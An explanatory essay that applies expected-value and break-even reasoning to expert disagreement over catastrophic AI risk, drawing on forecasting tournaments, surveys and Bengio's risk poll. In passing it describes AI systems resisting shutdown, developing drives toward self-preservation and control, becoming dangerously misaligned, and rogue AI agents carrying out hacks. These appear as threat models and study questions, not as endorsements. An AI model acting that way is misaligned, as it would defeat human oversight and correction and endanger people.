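# How much precaution to take about advanced AI when optimistic and pessimistic experts disagree

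## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Artificial intelligence has become far more capable within a few years, and the people who build and study it disagree about how likely still more capable systems are to cause a catastrophe. Some informed people put the chance at about one in a thousand, others at well over one in ten. While that disagreement lasts, governments and AI companies have to choose a level of precaution, including how much safety research to fund, which tests a model must pass before release, and whether to slow development. The same measure can seem urgent to someone who puts the risk at one in ten and wasteful to someone who puts it at one in a thousand.

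Policymakers who wait for the experts to agree are also making a choice. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects the fundamental disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course. This forecast may be wrong, but it has some support. In a tournament described in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, AI experts and generalist forecasters debated at length and barely converged.

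### Credence, catastrophe and expected value

Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from the frequency of past ones, as an insurer does with house fires, so the probabilities in this debate are credences. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone whose credence in an AI catastrophe is 0.2 thinks it about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 20 red balls and 80 white ones. A credence may be rough. Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, but he claims no precision and uses the figure to convey that several basic questions are still open. In a calculation, though, a rough 50% has the same effect as the 50% of a fair coin, so it is useful to check how much an answer changes when the number does.

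In forecasting surveys, a "catastrophe" usually means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. An "existential catastrophe" is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* makes permanent collapse measurable by defining it as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe but fall well short of an existential one, so a person can consistently give the two very different probabilities.

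"Optimists" are experts who give AI catastrophe a low probability, and "pessimists" are experts who give it a high one. The labels don't describe how useful they expect AI to be. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing its development because of the risks.

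Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays 50 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 5. When the outcomes are losses, it is easier to use expected loss, for which a smaller number is better.

### Kinds of precaution

From here on, a precaution means a measure that is certain to require some sacrifice now and is meant to lower the chance or size of a later catastrophe. Four kinds come up often, and they differ considerably in how much sacrifice they require.

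Research is usually the least disruptive precaution, because it takes money and staff but delays nothing. It includes work on making AI systems safe and on ways to slow AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, arguing that society "may need the option to buy time".

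The weakest form of testing is disclosure, where a company publishes its safety procedures and the tests it runs. Amodei supported disclosure laws at first, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he calls for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders of every model above a certain threshold of computing power. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Companies can also promise precautions without a law, as six American firms did in September 2026 when they signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

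Conditions on release go further, because they can keep a finished product off the market or restrict what it does. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model that testing had shown was too dangerous. Companies have already imposed milder conditions on themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because after testing they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models would.

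Delay is the precaution that sacrifices the most, since it postpones the benefits of AI along with the dangers. It need not cover the whole industry. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused part of its training after a series of hacks by rogue AI agents. Ten days later, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

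### A running example

A small example makes the disagreement easier to handle. Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy value of 100, in whatever unit one likes, so that a cost of 1 is a hundredth of everything at stake. The optimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and the pessimist puts it at 20%. Those two figures are real: they are the median forecasts of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 that the sceptical and the concerned participants gave at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute study. Everything else in the example is an invention for illustration, including the costs and effects of the three options:

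- No precaution costs nothing and leaves the risk as it is.
- Modest precaution costs 1 and halves the risk.
- Long delay costs 8 and removes 90% of the risk.

An option's expected loss is its cost plus the remaining probability of catastrophe multiplied by 100, the loss from a catastrophe. Modest precaution costs 1. The pessimist thinks it leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the expected loss is 11. The optimist thinks it leaves a 0.06% chance, so the expected loss is 1.06.

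| Option | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected loss, optimist (0.12%) | Expected loss, pessimist (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 20 |
| Modest precaution | 1 | 50% | 1.06 | 11 |
| Long delay | 8 | 90% | 8.01 | 10 |

The optimist and the pessimist rank the options in exactly opposite orders, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. However, they don't feel equally strongly about every step. The pessimist considers long delay only 1 unit better than modest precaution, while the optimist considers it nearly 7 units worse.

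Compared with doing nothing, modest precaution is worth 0.12 − 1.06 = −0.94 to the optimist and 20 − 11 = +9 to the pessimist. The difference between these values, 9.94, is the expected-value gap. It equals the difference between the two probabilities (19.88 percentage points) times the share of risk removed (a half) times the value at stake (100). Both sides subtract the same cost of precaution, so lowering that cost doesn't change the gap. But it can raise the optimist's value above zero, and then both sides choose the same action while still disagreeing by 9.94 about its worth.

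### The break-even probability

The decision turns on where a person's credence lies relative to a threshold. A precaution pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost. The average loss prevented is the probability of catastrophe times the share of risk removed times the value at stake. Setting this equal to the cost and solving for the probability gives

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of risk removed × value at stake).

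For modest precaution, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%. Someone should prefer modest precaution to nothing only if their credence is above 2%. The optimist, at 0.12%, is well below that threshold, and the pessimist, at 20%, is well above it.

The same calculation works with more than two options. Long delay is better than doing nothing when the risk is above 8 ÷ 90, or about 8.9%, but if modest precaution is also available, the relevant comparison is with modest precaution. Long delay costs 7 more and removes a further 40% of the original risk, so it is the better of the two only when the risk is above 7 ÷ 40, or 17.5%. In this example, the best choice is to do nothing below 2%, take modest precaution from 2% to 17.5%, and choose long delay above that. A decision-maker torn between 5% and 15% doesn't need to settle on one, because modest precaution is the best choice at both.

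Weather forecasters have used a version of this rule for decades. Roulston and Smith explain it with Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Running to the hill costs the villagers about $60 of work, and a wolf would take sheep worth $600, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. (Their version assumes that the villagers' response saves all the sheep, while the formula above allows for a precaution that removes only part of the risk.) A boy who follows the rule may be wrong as often as nine times in ten and still be right to shout. Similarly, if AI posed a hundred separate risks of 3%, each worth a precaution in the example, about 97 would come to nothing. The absence of a feared disaster is therefore weak evidence that the precaution was foolish.

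If people stop responding after too many false alarms, as the villagers do in the fable, the best threshold for issuing a warning rises. Roulston and Smith modelled the simplest case, in which forecast probabilities are evenly spread and the share of people who comply equals the probability at which warnings go out. Even when responding was a very small burden, the best threshold was about 58%. This matters to a government that relies on voluntary cooperation and expects to issue many warnings, but much less to a company deciding about its own next model.

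American regulators use a slightly different version of the break-even idea. When they cannot put a figure on a benefit, they often ask how large it would have to be to justify the cost. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, calls this breakeven analysis. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, applied it to a border-security rule meant to reduce terrorism, comparing the rule's costs to modelled losses from attacks, with casualties converted into money. Sunstein finds the method most useful when an agency can name a lower or an upper bound. In the running example the bounds are 0.12% and 20%, so both sides should accept any measure that halves the risk for less than 0.06 and reject any that does so for more than 10. For measures that cost between those amounts, the choice depends on the disputed probability.

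A sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute study remarked that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. That is correct for measures with a break-even probability below 1%, but not for every measure. Modest precaution has a break-even probability of 2%, so it is worth taking at 25% but not at 1%.

### Three sources of the gap

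In the example, the optimist and the pessimist disagree only about the probability, so the whole 9.94 comes from that disagreement. Real disagreements are less simple, and people who argue about "the risk" often disagree about a different term in the formula.

A forecast of the probability of disaster already includes a guess about what people will do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found that its two groups disagreed about how adequately society would respond to the dangers. An optimist who thinks the risk would be 2.4% if nobody did anything, and who expects precautions to remove 95% of it, will report 0.12%. But the "no precaution" row should use 2.4%, which is above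 the threshold for modest precaution. The example that compares 0.12% with 20% simplifies by treating both as the risk without further precaution, which may understate how much precaution some optimists would accept.

People who agree on the probability can also disagree about the benefits of AI. Much of the cost of delay is that benefits arrive late, so somebody who expects cures for major diseases within a decade will estimate a high cost. If long delay cost 20 instead of 8, the pessimist's expected loss from it would be 22, which is worse than doing nothing. Some of the costs are political. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a November 2026 panel the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". A person could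 share Hendrycks's estimate of the danger and still find that surveillance unacceptable. But large benefits can also strengthen the case for precaution, because a better future is a greater thing to lose. With 200 at stake and the cost still at 1, the break-even probability of modest precaution drops from 2% to 1%.

The case for a precaution also depends on whether it works. Suppose that a second pessimist also puts the risk at 20% but thinks modest precaution would remove only 2% of it, not half. The measure would prevent an expected loss of 0.4 at a cost of 1, and its break-even probability would be 50%, so this pessimist should vote with the optimist. Such doubts are common among people who take the risk seriously. Amodei did not back binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and laws written too soon might have added paperwork while missing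 the real hazards. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin explains why competing incentives in the industry could make a slowdown unlikely. Some critics would argue that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will take the lead. If they are right, the share of risk removed is negative, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the delay.

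## What experts estimate and why they still disagree

The newest large set of estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in the usual sense, the death of more than 10% of humanity. It also asked for their estimates if progress up to 2030 was slow, with AI only a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid, with AI matching or beating the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median answers appear in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

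| Assumption about AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk over the century is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so some of the apparent disagreement about danger may be disagreement about speed. One person could say 2% and another 10% because they expect different rates of progress, even if they agree about how dangerous AI would be in each scenario. The median expert also attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow.

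In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting long before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

### What a median leaves out

A median is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how far apart the others are. Two panels of nine experts could both have a median risk estimate of 5% but disagree by very different amounts. All nine experts on the first panel might say 5%, while on the second, four say 0.1%, one says 5% and four say 40%. In the running example, modest precaution is the best choice when the risk is between 2% and 17.5%. Everyone on the first panel would choose it, but only one person on the second would, while four would do nothing and four would choose long delay. A minister who saw only the medians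 would think the two panels had given the same advice.

In 2023, in the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 1,321 researchers answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so far above the median because a sizeable minority gave very high answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers in the same survey saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction. This figure is a range because Grace and colleagues asked the question in several ways.

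Well-known individuals disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero. Amodei has said 25%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

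Disagreement between experts is only part of the uncertainty, because most experts are unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both parts in the panel's first three surveys. On many questions, they asked each expert for a range as well as a central estimate. Experts' doubts about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the total variation, and differences between experts accounted for the other 51%.

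Suppose one expert thinks AI will assist with 10% of working hours, give or take 5 points, and another thinks 20%, also give or take 5. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Each expert's own variance is 5², or 25. The variance between the experts is also 25, because their central estimates each lie 5 points from the average of 15. The total variance is therefore split evenly between each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between them, and learning which expert was the better judge would remove half of it. Murphy and colleagues found an even split on questions about things like electricity use and drug sales, so it may not hold for catastrophe. Experts also disagreed widely on those questions. A quarter of them expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, and another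 quarter expected less than 10%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested twice whether experts can settle their differences by talking. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists with accurate records on short-range questions, and most of these had scored in the top 2% of an earlier forecasting competition funded by the US government. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and earned rewards for accurate predictions and for written reasons that improved other people's predictions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the final medians for AI, and *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes combined.

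| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters in every estimate, so part of the difference may reflect a general outlook unrelated to AI. But the groups disagreed more about AI than about catastrophic risk overall. The experts' estimated probability of a catastrophe from any cause was about twice the superforecasters', while their estimate for an AI catastrophe was between five and six times as high.

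Neither group's forecasting record since then justifies trusting it over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

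### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute's second attempt was smaller and more intense. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and supplied the two probabilities in the running example. The organisers recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by people in the wider effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

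The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

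Persuasion explains little of even that small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the deadlock. Lack of effort is not a good explanation either, at least on the sceptics' side, since they spent 80 hours on the project.

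### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

After failing to agree, the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They focused on questions that would have an answer by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has published code for scoring such questions in two ways. One score measures how much an answer is expected to change one person's estimate. The other, called value of discrimination, measures how much an answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates.

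For at least half of each group, the participants found a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause the catastrophe. In the study's example, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that a question will be answered "yes" at 20%. A yes would cut their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 25%, as they must, because someone who expected the answer to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already.

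The same rule makes it hard to find a question whose answer can be expected to bring two people's estimates closer together. Suppose the sceptic at 0.12% and the concerned expert at 20% agree that the answer has a 60% chance of being yes. The concerned expert would move to 28% after a yes and 8% after a no, which averages 20% when weighted by the chance of each answer. The sceptic would move to 0.18% or 0.03%, which averages 0.12%. The gap between them would be 27.82 percentage points after a yes and 7.97 after a no, so the expected gap is 19.88 points, the same as the gap they started with.

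We can expect the answer to a question to narrow the gap between two people's risk estimates only if they make different predictions about that answer (or if an answer could make the sceptic the more worried of the two). Suppose the sceptic thinks a yes is only 20% likely, and would put the risk at 0.4% after a yes and 0.05% after a no. If we use the midpoint of the two people's forecasts, a 40% chance of yes, the expected gap falls by a fifth, to about 15.8 percentage points.

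The real cruxes would narrow the gap much less than this invented one. The best of them was whether ARC Evals, a group that tests AI systems and is now called METR, would find before 2030 that an AI could operate on its own, including by resisting attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap for the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. This would make sense if the two groups had broadly similar expectations for the 2020s and disagreed about what would follow. Consistent with this, the study found that the short-term indicators it examined left most of the disagreement unexplained, so much of it could remain whatever happens by 2030.

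For both groups, another of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. The organisers thought participants would mostly take such a shift as a sign that surprising new information had emerged. Still, the result suggests that experts' answers to a survey are not fully independent of one another.

### The causes of the disagreement

The sceptics were much more worried about the distant future than their 0.12% estimate suggests. When the organisers extended the horizon to a thousand years and counted a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the original gap was therefore about when a disaster would happen and how complete it would be.

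Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments about existential risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have given long interviews. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, then compared about 7,500 conflicting pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where each pair first diverged. About 40% of these root disagreements were over cause and effect, 26% were over forecasts, and 11% were over values. Present-day facts accounted for only 19%, though they made up 39% of all the premises.

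The last figure might be too low because speakers often leave their values unspoken. But the models tried to reconstruct unstated premises, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 reconstructed arguments they checked. The adversarial collaboration also pointed to forecasts and causal beliefs as the source of disagreement, and its two months gave hidden moral differences ample time to emerge. Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, but the agreement between two studies with such different methods is some evidence for their shared finding.

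Much of the argument over cause and effect is about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their opinions formed two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw AI as an agent that might develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Koçak and colleagues found much the same division among the podcast guests. Optimists argued that engineers design AI and so needn't give it dangerous drives, while pessimists expected AI to develop capabilities and goals that nobody had designed.

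Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety theory. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the technical side of machine learning. Worry could easily be the cause of the difference in safety knowledge rather than its result, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had read the safety arguments at length and kept their views.

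The expected speed of progress is a more complicated cause of disagreement than the panel's slow and rapid scenarios suggest. In 2023 the two groups in the collaboration disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans. By spring 2026, superforecasters in general no longer expected slower progress than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The institute defined this as affordable AI that outdoes nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work. If it arrives, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. So expecting AI to arrive later can't be why some superforecasters are still less worried than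 the experts.

Optimistic experts may be relying on society to cope. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whom Koçak and colleagues compare, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually and defences to grow with them. For instance, he expects people to have their own AI assistants that filter out other AI systems' attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter does with unwanted email. Yampolskiy replies that such defences develop through failure and repair, and that nobody can repair an extinction. They disagree about whether humanity would survive the first serious failure, and past technologies cannot settle the question because none of them posed that problem.

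A difference in standards of evidence underlies these disputes. The sceptics in the collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. They distrusted long theoretical arguments because any step could be wrong. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continent. They were also more willing to follow an argument through several steps. Both precedents are real, and it isn't obvious which one applies to AI.

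The same difficulty appeared in the largest recent study of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts' opinions about catastrophe diverged most where they had no past frequencies to start from.

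### Where the groups agree

Experts and superforecasters agree about a good deal, including a serious chance that AI will cause great harm. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, while the general public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters also both saw an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

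Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together in how important they expect AI to be. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be as important as the technology of a century, such as electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be more important than that. The superforecasters' figures were within a few points. Both groups had raised their estimates since the previous summer, the superforecasters by more.

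Hadshar's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed less about near-term developments in AI than about its risks. Superforecasters and experts both still gave AI priority when considering which threats most deserved resources. A superforecaster can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still consider it a more pressing problem than other threats.

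Experts also agree to some extent about what to do. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. If these majorities are typical, researchers can want more caution without expecting catastrophe, although some might favour a slowdown for other reasons, such as AI's effect on jobs.

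### Who counts as an expert

Survey results depend heavily on which experts answer. In Field's survey, respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and Field had found most of them through a fellowship for people who work on AI safety. Only one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and contacting different people could easily have produced a different average.

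Murphy and colleagues chose their panel to include the prominent people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They found few significant differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, which suggests that profession matters less than whether someone has chosen to work on AI safety. That choice is hard to interpret because safety researchers have thought hardest about the question, but many of them entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have a proven record on geopolitical events a year or so away, but no one has shown that they can predict the end of civilisation.

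Survey results can be less representative when respondents select themselves more freely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2% on a similar question. The questions were worded somewhat differently and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people who attend an event about AI extinction are also unlikely to be typical.

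Recently, AI models have also begun to supply estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers, given the 2023 survey question, produced answers centred on 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes regular forecasts from four of the most capable models. In September 2026 their median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, more than double the human experts' 5%. For 2050 the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These estimates deserve some attention because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July 2026. However, they are hardly independent evidence, because the models learned about AI risk largely from what people have written about it.

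### What the question asks

The definition of catastrophe can change an estimate as much as the choice of expert. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies did nothing new. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 0.3% probability of an AI catastrophe by the same year. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed a million people or cost $100 billion, while the panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The same person could consistently give both answers. Part of the difference also comes from comparing an average with a median, since a few high answers raise an average much more.

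Even within the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters rated an AI catastrophe five to six times as likely as extinction by AI. The experts' figure for catastrophe was higher than the superforecasters' by about the same factor. Someone who compared the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe with the experts' 3% for extinction would wrongly conclude that the two groups nearly agreed.

In the running example, this kind of slip would change the decision. A loss of 100 is reasonable for extinction but too high for a disaster from which humanity recovers. Suppose a lesser catastrophe is a loss of 10. On the superforecasters' figures, the expected loss is then 0.38 from extinction and about 0.18 from lesser catastrophes (the remaining 1.75%, times 10), or roughly 0.56 in total. Modest precaution would prevent half of that, 0.28, but would itself impose a loss of 1, so it wouldn't be worth taking.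 On the experts' figures, the expected loss is 3 plus 0.9, so the same measure would prevent a loss of 1.95 and be worth taking. But if someone counted every catastrophe as a loss of 100, the superforecasters' 2.13% would be just above the 2% threshold, and modest precaution would appear worthwhile to both groups.

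## The argument from unresolved disagreement to precaution

An outsider who has heard both sides and still can't tell which is right may seem to have no basis for acting. Many people who worry about AI draw the opposite conclusion, that being unable to tell is itself a reason for precaution. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Informed experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and neither side has refuted the other.
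2. An outsider has no good ground for giving either side's view zero weight.
3. The outsider's own credence in catastrophe is therefore not negligible.
4. Some precautions cost far less than the loss they would avert, on average, at that credence.
5. The outsider should therefore take those precautions.

Step 1 is hard to deny, because two groups of forecasters argued for eight weeks in 2023 and their estimates still differed about 170-fold. Step 2 is easier to attack. Some people who have studied flying saucers for decades sincerely believe that aliens visit the Earth, yet a sensible outsider gives their view almost no weight. Disagreement matters only when both sides have some claim to expertise. Both sides of the AI dispute have one, since pioneers of the technology hold both views and neither camp has the better forecasting record. An outsider who studies the arguments may still decide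 that one side is probably wrong, but would have to be certain to give that side zero weight.

However, a weight above zero may still be very small. In the running example, an outsider who gives the pessimist (at 20%) a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the optimist (at 0.12%), has a credence of about 2.1%, just above the 2% break-even probability for modest precaution. If the pessimist gets only a one-in-a-hundred chance, the credence falls to 0.32%, and halving the risk is worth at most 0.16 units, less than the 1 unit that modest precaution requires. These are simple weighted averages, and some other ways of combining forecasts give the pessimist less influence. Whether a credence is "negligible" in step 3 therefore depends on how demanding the precautions in step 4 are.

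### Bengio's poll

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, offers a version of the argument that produces a number. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he asks experts for the probabilities of four narrower statements instead of asking one large question about catastrophe. The table shows these statements with answers from two imaginary experts.

| Statement | Optimist | Pessimist |
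|---|---|---|
| A. Within ten years we will know how to build superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford | 20% | 80% |
| B. If so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal | 5% | 50% |
| C. If A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned | 5% | 50% |
| D. If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us | 95% | 67% |
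| Resulting risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 20% |

The last row comes from Bengio's formula:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. The two experts differ by at most a factor of ten on each statement, but their final answers differ by a factor of about 200 because the differences multiply. People who disagree this much about catastrophe may disagree less than they seem to about each step towards it.

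Bengio then averages the final risk over all the experts in the poll. For these two, the average is about 10%. Averaging their answers to each statement first and then multiplying gives only 4.5%, but this is a mistake because it treats the four answers as unrelated, when the person who is more pessimistic about one statement is more pessimistic about all of them. With 100 at stake, a 10% risk is an expected loss of 10, so halving the risk would be well worth a cost of 1.

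Another advantage of the poll is that every statement assumes society makes no relevant change to its rules. The result is therefore the risk without further precaution, which most forecasts don't isolate.

Bengio calls his conclusion "agnostic prudence". He recommends starting now on measures that don't depend on knowing what a dangerous AI would look like, such as monitoring, licensing, reporting requirements and audits. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he gave a Canadian parliamentary committee similar advice, saying that because researchers disagree about the scenarios, governments should invest in seeing further ahead and make sure they avoid the catastrophic ones. In a later essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that scientific decision theory leads to the precautionary principle, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes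 as international law's response to threats whose existence scientists dispute. But averaging alone doesn't justify that principle, because it supports a precaution only when the expected loss averted is greater than the cost.

### Chappell's spread of models

In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell starts from doubt about how best to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe. Humanity has never wiped itself out, which suggests a very low risk. The apparent absence of alien civilisations could mean that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves, which suggests a high one. One could also defer to specialists or judge the arguments directly. Chappell doesn't know which method is best, so he spreads his credence across them. Because some of the reasonable methods give alarming answers, his overall estimate can't be close to zero.

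Chappell considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for the century and leans towards 1%, though he admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". Spreading credence across methods makes the estimate more stable, because a good objection to one method would lower the total without reducing it to zero. He can imagine an argument that would take him from 1% to 0.1%, but not one that would persuade him there was nothing to worry about.

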